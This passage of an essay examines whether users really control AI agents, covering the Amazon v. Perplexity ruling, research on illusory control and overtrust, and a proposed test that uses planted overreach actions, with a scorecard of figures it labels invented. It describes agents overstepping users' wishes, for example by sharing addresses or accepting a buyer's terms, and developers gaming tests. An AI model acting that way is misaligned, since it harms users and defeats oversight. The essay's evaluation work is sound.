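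The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) concluded for the court that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant as her tool. Comet runs on her computer, and only her browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions, but the court didn't consider this enough to show that Perplexity itself had entered Amazon's computers. In the Power Ventures case, the court had assumed access without examining it. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

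The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

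The court was ruling on a temporary order, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far. It didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what the assistant does. Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The user's permission weakened Amazon's hacking claims, but it didn't override the terms she had accepted as a customer.

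Amazon has since relied on those terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service, and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. People who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Relying on conditions that customers accepted makes them part of the dispute.

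Her permission should arguably decide because the account and the money are hers, and she could place the same order by hand. The appeals court thought that banning the assistant would reduce consumer choice. Amazon also has its own AI agents, so its rule keeps out competitors. Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. It also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

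Expecting an agent to identify itself is reasonable and needn't take the choice away from the user. But as long as shops use that identification to block agents, developers have a reason not to provide it. A rule that required agents to identify themselves and limited a shop's grounds for refusing them would deal with both problems, but the August ruling doesn't create one.

The ruling may not protect Muse even against a hacking claim. Unlike Comet, Muse runs in the cloud, so a machine outside the user's control may be contacting Amazon directly. The court expressly did not decide whether a company with a different kind of control over its assistant would itself be accessing Amazon. Users should check whether a platform allows agents before connecting one to an account they can't do without.

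## Testing whether the user is in control

A designer who wants to know whether users are in control has to test it, because feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control. A user will probably feel in control if she has set limits, read her agent's requests and checked the platform's rules. But the rule writers in Yan's experiment let through the most overreach and felt about as much in control as everyone else, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands.

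### How little control satisfies people

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it does better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could change its answers. In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate estimates earned up to $5. Participants could use a statistical model's forecasts, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

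Among people who had to use all of the model's forecasts or none, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47% chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, and the differences between these three groups could easily be due to chance. Moving each forecast by two percentiles can reduce the average error of 17.5 by at most 2 points, so some of these people accepted the model because they were given a say, even though it had almost no influence over the result.

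Limited control works well for forecasting. In a third experiment, people who could adjust a model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could change them freely. In the second round, people who chose limited adjustment were off by an average of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 20.3 for those who chose free adjustment and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. The limit kept people's forecasts close to the model's, which were more accurate than their own.

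An agent that answers messages is a different case because its user has information it lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve forecasts when people have important information that the algorithm doesn't. A seller, for example, knows whether she wants a stranger at her door tonight. If a slider for the agent's tone is enough to satisfy her, she may never notice that she can't control whether it arranges visits.

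### Controls that do nothing

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) ran an interview study and an online study with an experimental social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control was working at random. Users who blame themselves for a broken setting have little reason to report it.

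A later experiment, reported in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025), found a much weaker effect. In it, 762 people from a random sample of US households browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that showed random portions of the feed, and others had no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. The paper puts the original gain at about one point.

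Only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. Using the fake one raised the estimated chance that a person felt in control from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the slider in the 2018 study may have been useful even when it worked at random, because that feed showed only ten posts at a time and moving the slider brought up new ones.

In 17 experiments with 10,825 people, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found that being able to choose rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless choosing actually improved their chances (*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*).

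A designer therefore can't assume that a fake button will fool people. Someone choosing between identical lottery tickets can work out that the choice makes no difference, but the user of an agent usually can't, because she would have to know what the agent would have done under another setting. The greater danger for her is a real control that does less than she thinks, as "ask" did for Yan's rule writers.

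### Trusting an agent you helped to design

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would represent their preferences about home energy. Each person completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a description for the agent to work from. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description, answered three test questions, compared their answers with the agent's, and helped refine the agent where the answers differed. The person and the agent then separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

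Ten of the 12 users strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one agreed somewhat, and one strongly disagreed. On the new scenarios, though, agreement between agent and user on whether to support or oppose a proposal ranged from complete to almost none. People sometimes chose "neither", but the agents never did. The agents also resembled one another more than the people did, and they matched their users best on questions where most people agreed and the personal description hardly mattered.

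Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". By the end of the interview, most participants had seen their agent give good answers because they had helped fix the bad ones, but they had not seen how it handled anything new. People also tend to accept general statements as descriptions of themselves, and to value things they helped make. Some participants moved towards the agent's view. One had supported cheaper energy at certain times partly because it might discourage people from watching television all day. The agent instead raised the difficulty some households would have in changing their routines, and the participant said it had captured "everything that I would want".

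That participant may have learned something from the agent. People don't have settled views on energy tariffs, so some mismatches may reflect a change of mind. But changes of mind should produce disagreements in both directions. On a proposal to slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce, whenever the agent and the person took opposite sides, the agent was in favour.

The study shows that a user's approval of an agent she helped build is no substitute for testing it on situations she hasn't seen. The study is too small to show how common overtrust is. It also had no comparison group that received a finished agent, so it can't show that helping to build the agent caused the trust.

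### Control over what, and for what

A test should cover both control over the process, such as being able to shape what the AI produces, and control over outcomes, meaning what the person becomes able to do. Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *AI and Agency*, a nationally representative survey of Americans who use generative AI. People who felt more able to shape the AI's output also felt more in control of the experience and reported greater gains in capability.

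These are all self-reports, so someone who likes her AI may rate everything higher. Feeling in control still matters because it affects behaviour. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue from ethnographic research with 51 daily chatbot users that perceived gains in agency shape how people use AI. If so, a user may hand more over to an agent that only seems controllable.

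Iyer and colleagues also asked what people want from AI in the long term. People mainly valued practical help with completing tasks, finding information and learning, and reported fewer social and emotional benefits. The researchers contrast long-term preferences with immediate desires that people often regret. Someone who approves a request late at night may only want to clear the screen, so a test that treats every click as the user's wish would give a carelessly designeded agent a perfect score.

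### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Philosophers have proposed "meaningful human control" as a standard that doesn't depend on how users feel. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners supported the idea without a detailed account of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a person present isn't enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is involved in the process but doesn't meaningfully control it.

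Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Whether it does depends partly on what it would do if things were different. They give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. It was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photos, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

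The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose the furniture seller's agent tells a buyer that he can come on Saturday, and the seller is happy with that. The agent is tracking her plans and wishes only if it would have refused had she been away or not wanted visitors. If it says yes to every polite buyer, it was right by luck. A tester can check this by changing one fact at a time. The answer should change if the seller's trip is moved to Saturday, but not if the buyer's spelling is corrected.

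Tracing can fail even when everyone involved understands their own part. The company may know that a reply template contains the seller's address but expect her to take responsibility for sending it. She may accept responsibility for her messages but believe the agent will ask before sharing her address. Robb and Meta were in much the same position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

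### Are the conditions too vague to measure?

A designer may object that neither condition specifies what to measure. The seller wants a good price, the buyer wants an honest answer, and the platform wants both to follow its rules, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave it to the context to determine whose reasons matter and how responsive the system must be. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, but a designer still needs a unit for measuring it. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept remains relatively vague and contested in law. Tracing is even harder to measure because it depends on what a person understands, which a log doesn't record.

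The objection is a good reason not to use the conditions as a universal standard, but a designer can still measure them for one kind of agent. For the seller, the relevant reasons can be her own, within the law and the platform's rules. The tester can count how often the agent changes its behaviour when a relevant fact changes, and how often it behaves the same when an irrelevant fact changes. To check the user's side of tracing, the tester can ask her to predict what the agent will do in ten new situations. If she gets only six right, she doesn't understand the agent well enough to take responsibility for what it does.

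These measures don't show whether the user's aims are good. A dishonest seller may be fully in control of an agent that lies exactly as she wishes.

### A test procedure

The procedure below is a proposal. It borrows the planted actions from Yan's and Anthropic's experiments, and the comparison on unseen situations from Fell.

1. Recruit people who would really use such an agent. Tell them that some of its actions will be staged, but not which ones, and get their agreement. Use test accounts, with members of the team playing the buyers, so that nothing staged reaches a real stranger.
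2. Before they see the agent's choices, ask them what they would want in 20 situations, with the consequences spelled out. Ask again a week later and keep the answers that haven't changed. These are their considered wishes.
3. Let them use the agent for at least two weeks before counting anything, so that habits can form.
4. Plant overreach actions that each person has said they don't want. Spread them thinly among ordinary work. In some, the agent should ask for approval, in some it should act without asking, and in some the harm should build up over several harmless-looking messages.
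5. Have the agent start a run of unwanted but harmless actions, such as putting the wrong labels on messages. Time how long it takes the user to notice and then to stop it.
6. At the end, ask how much in control they felt, and have them predict the agent's behaviour in ten new situations.

| Measure | How to count it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | Planted actions that never took effect, whoever or whatever stopped them | Protection that exists only on the settings page |
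| Required actions completed | Necessary actions that went through | An agent that is safe because it does very little |
| Requests per day | Every question that interrupts the user | A design likely to cause approval fatigue |
| Time spent | Answering requests, changing settings and correcting work | Short requests that lead to long repairs |
| Agreement with considered wishes | Decisions that match the user's stable answers | Approvals given out of habit |
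| Time to stop | From the first unwanted action until the agent halts | A stop button that users find too late |
| Share of harm reversed | Loss recovered, divided by the total loss from overreach that got through | An undo feature that can't repair what matters |

Basing the planted actions on each person's own answers keeps extra actions that the person welcomes from counting as overreach, as they could in Yan's experiment. Using more planted actions also makes the estimate more precise. If users and software block 60% of 40 actions, the true rate could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower. With 400 actions, the margin is about 5 points, though it will be somewhat wider if many of the actions come from the same few people.

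The test team should hide some scenarios from the developers, who might otherwise build a filter that recognises little beyond the tests. It should also pool results across users. A seller may think her agent made one odd decision, but results from 50 sellers could show that the agent nearly always errs towards accepting the buyer's terms.

### A worked scorecard

Suppose a company tests two designs of a message agent, Tailored and Gated, each with 50 furniture sellers over four weeks. In Tailored, the seller describes herself in an interview and adjusts sliders for tone and caution, and the model decides when to ask her. In Gated, software holds every message about a price, a pickup time or an address until she approves it. Gated also delays other messages by ten minutes and puts a stop button on her phone's lock screen.

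**All the numbers in this table are invented.**

| Measure | Tailored | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control (1 to 5) | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Sellers who would keep using it | 82% | 64% |
| Planted overreach blocked | 180 of 400 (45%) | 328 of 400 (82%) |
| Required actions completed | 3,840 of 4,000 (96%) | 3,680 of 4,000 (92%) |
| Approval requests per day | 3 | 8 |
| Time spent per day | 24 seconds | 2 minutes |
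| Agreement with considered wishes | 71% | 84% |
| Median time to stop | 40 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Share of harm reversed | 20% | 50% |

Sellers like Tailored better than Gated, and it interrupts them less. But with Tailored, 55% of the planted overreaching actions went ahead, and sellers reversed only a fifth of the resulting harm. With Gated, 18% went ahead, and sellers reversed half the harm. If every planted action was equally harmful, 44% of the potential harm remained with Tailored and 9% with Gated.

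Whether that protection is worth the extra work depends on how often the agent overreaches in ordinary use. Suppose a typical overreach would take up two hours of a seller's time. Gated then saves her 42 minutes per overreach on average. But each week it takes about 11 more minutes of her time and leaves her nearly one more action to do by hand, which might take 4 minutes. Gated therefore saves her time overall if the agent would otherwise overreach at least once every three weeks or so. If the agent overreaches less often, the sellers who prefer Tailored could be right that it takes less of their time.

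Some harms should rule out a design instead of being counted in that sum. For example, a company might decide not to sell either design if it ever gives out an address without the seller's agreement, however much time it saves.

The company could also try to make Gated more pleasant, without weakening it, by adding Tailored's interview and tone slider. Dietvorst and colleagues' results suggest that even small choices can make a system more acceptable. The company should leave out the caution slider unless the test shows that moving it changes what the agent does.

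### How often to repeat the test

A good result applies only to the model, tools and users in the test, so the company should run the automated part, with staged buyers and no human users, before releasing any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. This costs little and can catch an update that makes the agent worse at keeping an address private, even when the settings page looks the same.

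The part of the test that involves people needs repeating because their habits change even if the software doesn't. A reasonable schedule is once before launch, every three months after that, and whenever the company changes the approval screen or the default permissions. Each round should include new users and people who have had the agent for months. If the experienced users block much less of the agent's overreach than the new users do, the company should look for approval requests it can remove before it adds warnings.

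A single user can run a smaller version in ten minutes, once a month and after any major update. She can have a friend pose as a buyer, ask for her address and a price below her minimum, and ask whether she is away this weekend. She should then try the stop button from her phone and restore something the agent has moved.

Passing such a test doesn't prove the agent is safe. An agent that gives out private details in a quarter of such conversations would still get through ten without a mistake about 6% of the time. The seller should therefore keep withholding her address until she has agreed to a visit, even if her agent has passed every test.
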